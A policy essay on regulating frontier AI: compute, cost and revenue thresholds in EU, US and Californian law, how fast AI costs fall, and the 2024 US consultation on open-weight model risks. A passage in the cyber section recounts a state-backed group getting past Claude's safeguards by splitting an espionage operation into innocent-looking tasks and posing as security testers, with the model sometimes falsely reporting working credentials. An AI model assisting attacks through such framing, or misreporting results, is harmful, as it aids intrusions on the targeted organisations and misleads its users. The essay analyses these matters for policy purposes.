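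The premises are true, and the executive order reflected them by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models. But the Bureau wanted to know about training runs planned for the next six months, and nobody can measure a model's performance before it is trained. Performance tests also need good benchmarks, and SIIA warned the Bureau in the same consultation that current ones were "imperfect proxies" that developers might game and that would probably change.

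The rule would have placed a fairly small burden on the developer of a harmless model above the threshold. The developer would have had to email the Bureau and then answer its questions within 30 days, but would not have needed permission to train or release anything. This is a good reply to the complaint that a compute threshold covers harmless models, but it does not address dangerous models below the threshold, whose developers would never have received the questions.

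The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a grave danger, largely agreed with the Center about the facts. MIRI (2024) told the Bureau that compute was an "imperfect proxy", because developers can improve a model after training by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers, but still considered it the best measure available. To compensate, it proposed more reporting, including prompt notice of any large run missing from a company's last quarterly report. It also wanted cloud providers to identify customers who bought significant amounts of compute just below the threshold, in case they were splitting up their work to avoid it.

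LawAI, a legal research institute, defended numerical thresholds in comments on a draft report for California's governor. It pointed out that governments draw such lines in every other field, even though most characteristics are a matter of degree and nothing special happens at a particular number. A threshold keeps a rule proportionate by exempting most people.

### Whether a fixed line goes out of date

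In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener about his bill, SB 1047, a16z (2024) recalled the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern smartphone. It said that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, training compute would have grown from the amount used for Llama 3.1-405B to 10^26 operations in about eight months.

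MIRI worried instead about better algorithms, which by its estimate halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate held, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the executive order was issued in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 in October 2026, less than half the EU threshold.

Rising spending and better algorithms both make a fixed threshold outdated, but they call for opposite corrections. As developers spend more, the threshold covers more models, and a regulator who wants to cover only the frontier has to raise it. Better algorithms make dangerous abilities possible below the threshold, so a regulator who wants to cover a fixed level of danger has to lower it, as MIRI suggested the Bureau might need to do. Before officials can keep a promise to update a threshold, they have to decide whether it is meant to track the frontier or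 a level of danger, and a threshold that tracks danger will eventually cover small companies.

Every regulator accepted that thresholds need updating. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure that does not require a new law, and California's technology department has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year. But Appenzeller and Perault (2025), two members of Andreessen Horowitz's staff, doubted in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that any regulator could keep up. They cited a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require approval for models above one billion parameters, which two years later would have covered most commercial models. Compute thresholds have not kept up much better. The drafters of the 2023 order had expected the Commerce Department to revise its 10^26 threshold regularly. American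 bills often took their high compute threshold from that order, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the same number appears in the export controls that China proposed in October 2026.

### Distillation, inference and borrowed compute

Appenzeller and Perault also described a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about a million worked answers from one of DeepSeek's own stronger models. They estimated that the fine-tuning probably cost less than $1,000. The formula above gives a little over $2,000 if each answer was 4,000 tokens long, so their estimate is reasonable. The fine-tuning would have used less than a fifty-thousandth of 10^26 operations.

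Someone concerned about safety would worry that the rule misses such a model, but Appenzeller and Perault worried more that the rule would cover it. They estimated that Meta and DeepSeek together spent close to $1 billion on all the research behind the model, and feared that a regulator who added up everyone's spending would put a start-up over a threshold meant for large companies. This is a fair criticism of a badly written cost test, but SB 1047's test counted compute, not research, and a legislature can specify whose compute counts.

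Some laws count more than the initial training run towards their computing thresholds. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic training data and fine-tuning. SB 53 includes any later training that a developer does on an earlier model. New York's RAISE Act dealt with distillation most directly. As first passed by the legislature in June 2025, it covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's fine-tuning would still have cost far less than that.

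Compute used at inference is harder to account for. MIRI gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which performs better when it uses more compute on each answer. Users can therefore get better results from a model long after its developer has reported its training compute, and a training threshold does not count the compute they use. A regulator could test models with as much compute per answer as users can afford, but it would first have to know which models to test.

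### Andreessen Horowitz's objection to the $100 million test

The letter to Wiener called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above it. As evidence, it said that many start-ups, including several in which the firm had invested, had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill applied only if the compute for a single model cost more than $100 million, and a company can spread the money it raises over several models, salaries and experiments.

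The firm also misread the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded this threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. None of the three was a fine-tuned version of a covered model, so the clause the firm quoted did not apply to them.

The firm also called it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups, because computers keep improving. Better computers would have had the opposite effect under the main test. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a model has to be larger before the bill applies to it. A start-up would have come under that test only by spending more than $100 million on compute for one model. Some start-ups do spend that much, and a company that does may still have only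 fifty employees and very few lawyers. But the firm was asking Wiener to exempt some very expensive models, and describing their developers as "start-ups" understates that expense.

The firm was right that the fine-tuning clause had no cost threshold. Later that month legislators added one of $10 million. On the assumptions above, 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $42 million, so the new threshold would have exempted nobody until chips rented for less than 50 cents an hour. The firm had also objected that a new state agency could change the definition of a covered model after 2026 with unlimited discretion. The final bill still let a state agency change the computing-power threshold but fixed the $100 million cost threshold in the statute.

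### Counting revenue instead

By 2025 Appenzeller and Perault wanted lawmakers to base thresholds on revenue instead of compute or training cost. A company with a large income can pay for lawyers and auditors, and revenue is much easier to measure than the cost of a model that several companies have worked on in turn. They criticised a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold as far too low. They pointed to a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a competition bill in Congress with a $550 billion cutoff as better examples.

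When this was published in May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned far less than $100 billion a year. A rule with that threshold would have exempted both, though they were among the companies most likely to build a dangerous model. Andreessen Horowitz has reportedly bought shares in one of them. Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but not of what its models can do. For example, the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence had no product to sell when it raised $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz.

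California and New York accepted the argument about small companies but not the firm's numbers. They kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold of $500 million, one two-hundredth of the Texas figure. The small-company argument has had the most visible effect on American law of all the industry's objections to thresholds. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover laboratories that a test based only on revenue misses because they have no customers.

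### The European Commission's consultation of 2025

In April and May 2025 the European Commission consulted on guidelines about which companies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover. The lower tier of these rules applies to models that pose no systemic risk and requires documentation and a copyright policy. The Act does not set a computing power threshold for this tier, so the Commission had to suggest one.

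The European Commission's consultation draft suggested a threshold of 10^22 training operations, which cost about $14,000 on the assumptions used here. That threshold could have brought in university projects and very small companies. In July the final guidelines raised it tenfold, to 10^23 operations, or about $140,000. The preamble to the Act treats a model as general enough to count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. Training a billion-parameter model on as much text as Llama 3.1-405B would take about 9 × 10^22 operations, so the higher threshold fits the Act better.

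Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or $18 million, so nearly everyone who fine-tunes it falls below the threshold.

The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but kept it as the most practical measure for now. It could not use the guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, because the threshold is set in the Act, which guidelines cannot amend.

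### Thresholds based on capability

In 2026 American officials began to try the alternative the Center for Data Innovation had wanted. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Companies may offer those models to the government for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make this access compulsory. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do and has no fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

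A capability test can cover a cheap model that is good at breaking into computers and exempt an expensive one that is not. But a developer can work out its training compute with a short formula before it rents any chips, whereas it cannot check its model against a classified benchmark. This matters little under a voluntary scheme, but under a compulsory one a start-up might not know whether the law applied to it until it had finished the model. Andreessen Horowitz had already complained that SB 1047 was "troublingly vague". Anthropic suggested in its framework that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

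## The claim that AI is getting cheaper, and what follows from it

When Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, it assumed that dangerous models would take less and less compute to train. Others claim more broadly that AI in general is getting cheaper. Some in industry conclude from this that controls on models are futile and thresholds will soon be obsolete, while some safety groups conclude that governments must act sooner because more people will be able to afford dangerous capabilities.

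"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to four different costs:

- the price of a token from a model of a given capability
- the cost of completing a task to a given standard, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses
- the cost of training a model of a given capability
- the cost of training the best model available

Customers care about the prices of tokens and tasks, while most rules on frontier models apply to training. Estimates of how these costs change each year range from a fall of several hundredfold to a rise of more than threefold. A respondent who quotes the wrong estimate may get the direction of the change wrong as well as its size.

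### The price of a token

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a blog post published by Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only OpenAI's GPT-3 could do this, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, could do it for $0.06. The price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, the price had fallen 62-fold in the 20 months since GPT-4 came out, or about twelvefold a year.

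Appenzeller warned that his method had limits because developers can train models on the test questions, and that the price decline might slow. He also noted that OpenAI's leading model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch, so the best model had not become cheaper per token. He made no argument about regulation in the post, and ended by calling it a great time to be an entrepreneur.

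Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, applied much the same method to six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long reasoning before they answer. When it also limited the data to prices from 2024 onward, the median rose to 200-fold.

The highest rates of price decline come from very short periods. Epoch estimated the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, from four models released within seven months. The trend line through their prices falls 53-fold, from $11.09 to $0.21, which would be nearly 900-fold if it continued for a full year. Epoch said it was unclear whether the fastest declines would persist.

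*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of the whole market, found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the typical price of a given capability changed from month to month. Statistical agencies use similar methods to track computer prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. All of the decline came in 2025, and prices were roughly flat in the first seven months of 2026. A customer who stayed with the same model saved only about 7 per cent a year, because most of the improvement came with new models.

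Zhu's estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Without six benchmarks that developers may have trained on, the estimated decline drops to 29 per cent a year, and the interval includes zero. Buyers with private discounts may have done better than the list prices suggest.

Zhu studied the market and Appenzeller the cheapest model, but that explains only part of the difference between their findings. In Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell by 37 per cent a year, far less than tenfold. The tenfold figure is a poor guide to prices in 2026 because it describes an earlier period, when prices started very high and a handful of companies sold the models.

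### The cost of a task

A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

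Some of that decline came from competition and cheaper chips. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because many companies can host them, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this figure at 3.22-fold for GPQA Diamond, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

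Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending per answer. A customer who always buys the best model can therefore pay more each year even as every existing capability gets cheaper.

Epoch's later report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cheapest model at each level on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. One level on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The decline slowed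 as a capability aged, from 66 per cent a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a level to 32 per cent a quarter (less than fivefold a year) two years later.

Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen at all, and withdrew a result on this that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper. But Zhu had token counts from only one point in time, and the data covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. The two studies are largely compatible, because Epoch's estimate describes a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every time one appears, which few customers do.

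Costs are especially hard to summarise for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese model, at October 2026 list prices. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use varied greatly between coding problems, and even between runs, and that using more tokens did not raise the success rate.

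When the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, it named lower AI costs for customers among the benefits across industry sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The evidence mostly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models made up most of the best-value options at low and medium prices in November 2025, although closed models had the highest scores.

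Closed models have also brought prices down. Zhu attributes about a third of the February 2025 price drop to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, but nearly two-thirds of the larger drop that September to two small closed models from OpenAI.

### The cost of training an equally capable model

The compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard has been falling since long before chatbots appeared. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reported that it was falling faster than Moore's Law, the long-running trend of steady improvement in computer chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites their result for image recognition. In 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, took 97.7 per cent less compute than the original had, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

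For language models, the best-known recent estimate is much higher and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It then estimates how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since these share a training recipe but differ in size. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data.

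Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but their range runs from no fall to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama models. The Llama 2 generation implies a fall of about fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 generation about 20-fold. They could not explain the difference, and each generation had only four models.

In its comments to the Commerce Department, MIRI estimated a halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. MIRI chose the right measure, because the proposed rule used training compute. Its rate is on the cautious side, so the department could have relied on it without exaggerating the problem.

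Token prices are a bad substitute for estimates like these. Appenzeller explains that tokens are cheap partly because developers now train small models on far more text than they once considered worthwhile. This makes each answer cheaper but the training more expensive.

In his own example, the price of a token fell a thousandfold while the training compute only halved. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which by the usual formula takes 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Meta trained Llama 3.2 3B, with 3.2 billion parameters, on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, and also used larger Llama models to help. The newer model scores well above 42 on MMLU, so a developer who wanted only to match GPT-3 could have spent much less. But the thousandfold fall is a badly misleading measure of what it now costs to build such a model.

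### The cost of the best model, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on its best model will spend $1.2 billion two years later. Andreessen Horowitz gave a similar figure for the growth of training compute in its letter about SB 1047. Better algorithms have not reduced spending at the frontier, because developers use the savings to build more capable models.

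DeepSeek appeared to break this pattern in December 2024. Its technical report on V3, an open-weight model, gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, and many commentators compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. But DeepSeek had calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of a computing cluster.

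The figure is credible for the costs it covers. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $4.6 million under the same assumptions that give $14 million for a training run at the EU threshold.

A fair comparison is with the final training run of another model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was released five months earlier and would have cost about $53 million on the same assumptions. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 57 per cent on GPQA Diamond and the Llama model 50 per cent, though V3 used about a tenth of the compute. That was a major improvement in efficiency, but a newcomer with $5.6 million could not necessarily have done the same without DeepSeek's earlier research.

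### How long it takes for $100 million to become $1 million

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it costs $1 million is

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

| Fall in cost each year | Time until it costs $1 million | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | MIRI's estimate for training compute is 2.8-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | The central estimate of Ho and colleagues for training compute |
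| 10-fold | 2 years | Appenzeller's rate, but for tokens and not for training |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | Slightly above the top of the range in Ho and colleagues |

Cheaper chips shorten these times a little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed, this cuts the cost nearly eightfold a year, so it reaches $1 million in 2.2 years.

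These differences matter to a legislature. The House of Lords committee called for evidence on language models in July 2023, and the Lords debated its report 16 months later. If costs fell 60-fold a year, a capability that cost $100 million at the start would have cost less than $1 million by the debate. If they fell threefold a year, it would still have cost about $22 million.

### Whether falling costs make controls futile

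The argument that controls are futile depends on three premises: the cost of any given capability falls quickly, more people will soon be able to afford it than any government can control, and there is no point in imposing a control that will eventually stop working.

Krikorian (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the Nvidia-led letter in favour of open models. He writes that costs keep falling, that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop, and that there is no single kill switch. He also mentions Kimi, a new Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any laptop has. The fact that it is already too late to control the models that run on laptops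 does not show that it is too late to control the most capable ones.

The premise that costs are falling is true, although nobody knows precisely how fast training is getting cheaper. The premise that many developers can build these models is true only of older capabilities. Building a frontier model costs more every year, so few companies can afford to do it at any one time, and a government can find them. A rule that applies to each new frontier model before release does not depend on controlling everyone who can later build something similar.

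A temporary control can still be useful, and the claim that it is pointless is the weakest part of the argument. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, even a year's delay gives companies time to use the model to find and fix their own flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Whether the delay justifies the burden of the rule depends on the capability and on how the rule is designed.

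Industry has a better case on thresholds. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, yet V3 outscored Llama 3.1-405B, which had used nearly four times that threshold. If the EU had set its threshold to catch models as capable as Llama 3.1-405B, the threshold would have been out of date within five months. This is a good reason to revise thresholds often and to let officials designate models below them, as the European Commission can, but not to exempt a company that is spending more than ever on a larger model.

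Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about start-ups that spend over $100 million on training is consistent with falling costs only if those start-ups are trying to match or beat the latest frontier models. A start-up that only wants last year's capabilities should be able to train a model for much less, or download one for free.

### Whether falling costs mean that rules must come sooner

The safety argument also starts from the falling cost of AI. It adds that frontier models have dangerous capabilities or soon will, that high cost is a large part of what keeps those capabilities from people who would misuse them, and that rules adopted now would help. Cost data cannot show whether a capability is dangerous, so the argument always depends on separate evidence about risk.

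The premise about money is only partly true. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that training a large model also takes talented researchers, and that access to a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. A well-funded company or a government might have both the researchers and the compute, but a lone criminal with $1 million probably would not.

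Such a person is more likely to use an existing model than to train one, so a developer's decision to release a model's weights matters much more here than the cost of training the next model. The price of a task does affect how much someone can do. A fraudster making one attempt gains little if the price falls from $8.46 to $0.055, but one making 100,000 attempts would save more than $800,000.

Falling costs also limit what an early rule can achieve. A reporting duty for training runs that cost $100 million does not cover someone who trains an equally capable model for $1 million a few years later. Safety groups can ask governments to keep lowering the threshold, as MIRI suggested, but the rule would then cover more and more small developers and become harder to enforce. The industry argument is right to the extent that a rule on frontier training can only delay the spread of a capability.

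Advocates of urgent rules therefore have a reason not to quote the fastest estimates, even though these make the problem look more urgent. At 60-fold a year, a rule would gain little more than a year, and most legislatures would need longer than that to pass it. At three- to sixfold, it might gain two to four years, which is enough to be useful.

Governments can use that time well by spending much more to run models in tests than most users would pay. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks when more is spent on running them, and that the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. An expensive test can therefore show what ordinary users will be able to do later.

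OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If that cost fell thirteenfold a year, the same performance would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. Epoch measured the thirteenfold rate on other benchmarks, so these figures are only a rough guide. But an official who saw a dangerous capability at $3,000 a task would have good reason to start preparing before the cost fell to $18.

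## What open weights add to risk: the US consultation of 2024

In 2024 the US government held a consultation on how much danger a developer adds by releasing a model's weights. In February NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gave the public 30 days to comment on the risks and benefits of open weights. In July it reported to the President, advising against restrictions for now but recommending that the government watch for signs of danger.

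NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reports that the consultation received 332 comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a round-up by a group that promotes open-source software, gives 362. NTIA's figure is probably the better one because the agency ran the consultation, but neither organisation explains the difference.

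### What the agency asked

President Biden's executive order told the agency to study "dual-use foundation models". These are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to become so. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control.

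NTIA asked whether the risks change when a developer also publishes its training data and code, whether open weights threaten privacy or fairness, and whether some form of access between open and closed would strike a better balance. It also asked for ideas for voluntary or mandatory rules that would still work as fine-tuning takes less computing power.

The size limit was a poor fit for the subject. Evo, a model that works with DNA, had only 7 billion parameters, and many of the tools people used to make abusive images had that many or fewer. Meta's Llama 3 8B also fell below the limit, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA acknowledged the problem and discussed smaller models despite the limit.

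### What the respondents argued

Companies that release open models or build on them mostly opposed restrictions. Meta asked for common standards for assessing risk and argued that the wide availability of American open models served the national interest. Databricks, a data company with its own open model, wanted open weights to be legal "even at the frontier level", with any duties falling on the businesses that deploy models. The start-up investor Y Combinator pointed to the growing number of young companies that relied on open models.

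Andreessen Horowitz repeated the warning it had given in Britain about AI companies that use claims of danger to keep out competitors. It also argued that openness improves safety, because if much of the economy relies on a few closed models, one compromised model could do damage everywhere. This is a real risk, but NTIA noted that a sufficiently popular open model could create the same dependence. The argument also has no bearing on what a malicious user might do with the weights.

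Google and Microsoft were more guarded, as they had been before the Lords committee in Britain. Google called the benefits of open models profound but said their use might accelerate harms such as deepfakes and disinformation. Microsoft supported a healthy open-source ecosystem. It also warned that even careful developers' precautions would sometimes fail, and that a foreign state might steal an advanced model. Such a theft would give a hostile state the weights of a closed model.

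OpenAI gave the most concrete example in favour of closed models. It and Microsoft had caught hackers linked to foreign states using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and cut off their access. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. NTIA repeated the example and also concluded from it that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. OpenAI also conceded that catastrophic risks from future models were inherently uncertain.

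In its notes, NTIA cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's equivalent as a possible basis for wider industry norms. Anthropic's policy commits the company to adding safeguards as its models become more capable.

The trade associations wanted evidence before the government made rules. The Business Software Alliance wanted officials to understand the added risk better before considering specific policies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted decisions based on "sound science". Neither explained how the government would get the evidence if developers did not have to provide it.

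Mozilla defended open models but did not present them as a solution to monopoly. It told NTIA that large companies had long profited from open-source work without reinvesting in the people who did it. Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford expected open models to increase competition among products built on AI, but not among suppliers of computing and chips.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, was concerned that Chinese laboratories were already building on Meta's published designs. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, emphasised that nobody can reverse a release. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, recommended staged release, in which a developer first offers controlled access and publishes the weights only if no serious problem emerges. The Transformative Futures Institute preferred to keep models behind an interface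 where the developer could block harmful requests.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was perhaps the most useful of the respondents who worried about safety. It considered the biological risks grave enough for the government to prepare export controls on open models, so that officials could use them quickly if the models became dangerous, but it did not ask for immediate controls. The agency eventually gave similar advice.

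### How to measure marginal risk

Respondents on nearly all sides agreed that officials should look at marginal risk, meaning the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. NTIA quotes 17 of them on this point, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Johns Hopkins. They did not all mean the same thing by the term, and estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on what the open release is compared with.

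The agency counted a risk of open models as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater than the risk from closed models of the same class.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- The risk comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already public.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 per cent when attackers have only search engines, 1.4 per cent when they also have closed models, and 1.5 per cent when someone releases an open model as well. The release adds 0.1 percentage points compared with a world that already has closed models, but 0.5 points compared with search engines alone. The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to block this release, and the larger one shows how much AI has added to the risk altogether.

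Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, an academic paper that the agency cited in at least 15 of its notes. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, after allowing for those defences.
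5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

People at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which all had an interest in open models, helped write the paper. Its method is still sound, because a critic of open models can follow the same steps and reach the opposite conclusion.

### A biological threat

Someone with no laboratory training might use an open model to help make a known virus. Before such models existed, this person could already find a great deal of information online. NTIA pointed out that making a pathogen also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Existing defences include laws against biological weapons and controls on who can buy certain materials.

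The agency judged in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. It relied partly on a RAND study in which teams planned biological attacks with and without a language model. Johns Hopkins objected that such studies were small and that none had tested models deliberately trained on virology.

A later and better test was *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. But the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The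 trial also did not compare open models with closed ones.

OpenAI made that comparison in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on biological and hacking tasks, as a well-resourced attacker might. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Compared with existing open models, it might have added slightly to biological capability. OpenAI was evaluating its own model and wanted to release it, but unlike many safety tests, this one was run on the model in the state in which an attacker would use it.

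Developers have some defenses against this threat. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from models' training data. The models resisted a substantial attempt to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Johns Hopkins had given NTIA a less encouraging example, in which someone fine-tuned Evo, within a month of its release, on proteins from a family of viruses that infect humans.

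On this evidence, the open models of 2025 probably added little biological risk. The risk from later models is much less certain, because the best trial used models from mid-2025 and a more capable assistant might help novices with the practical steps that most of them could not complete.

### A cyber threat

Criminal or state-backed groups could use an open model to break into companies, but NTIA doubted that many hackers would switch from free tools they already had, such as Metasploit, which automates known attacks. It thought open models would help attackers most in the near term with phishing, where a model writes convincing messages to trick people into giving up their passwords. Criminals had reportedly already used Meta's Llama 2 to help write a tool for downloading employees' login details.

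Existing defences against cyberattacks include fixing flaws, scanning for intruders and, with a closed model, banning the user. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows the uses and limits of such bans. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had got into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though the model sometimes wrongly reported finding working login details. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and posing as security testers. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims.

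Both sides can use this case. It supports the view that closed models are not a safe baseline, since a capable group chose one and got past its safeguards. The reported bypass of Mythos 5 and Fable 5's safeguards in 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted. But Anthropic could see the attack and stop it. If the group had downloaded an equally capable model, probably nobody would have connected the intrusions with AI.

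The record of misuse is hard to interpret because developers of closed models keep logs and publish some of the cases they find, while the developer of an open model usually has no logs to search. A shortage of known attacks with open models is therefore only weak evidence that few have taken place.

Tests of the models are more informative. The version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues trained for hacking was also worse at it than o3, so releasing gpt-oss probably gave little extra help to attackers who could get around a closed model's safeguards, though it may have helped other attackers more. The net effect on risk also depends on how quickly defenders act, since they can run the same open model on their own machines to find and fix flaws without sending sensitive code to a supplier.

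### The case against marginal risk

One problem with the concept is that a badly protected closed model can make an open one look harmless. If anyone can trick a closed model into giving dangerous help, then publishing equally dangerous weights adds little risk under the agency's first condition. NTIA anticipated this problem and said that one unsafe system did not make it wise to release another, and that the government should manage the risks of both. This is a good answer as long as the government acts on the closed model, but otherwise the comparison gives both developers an excuse.

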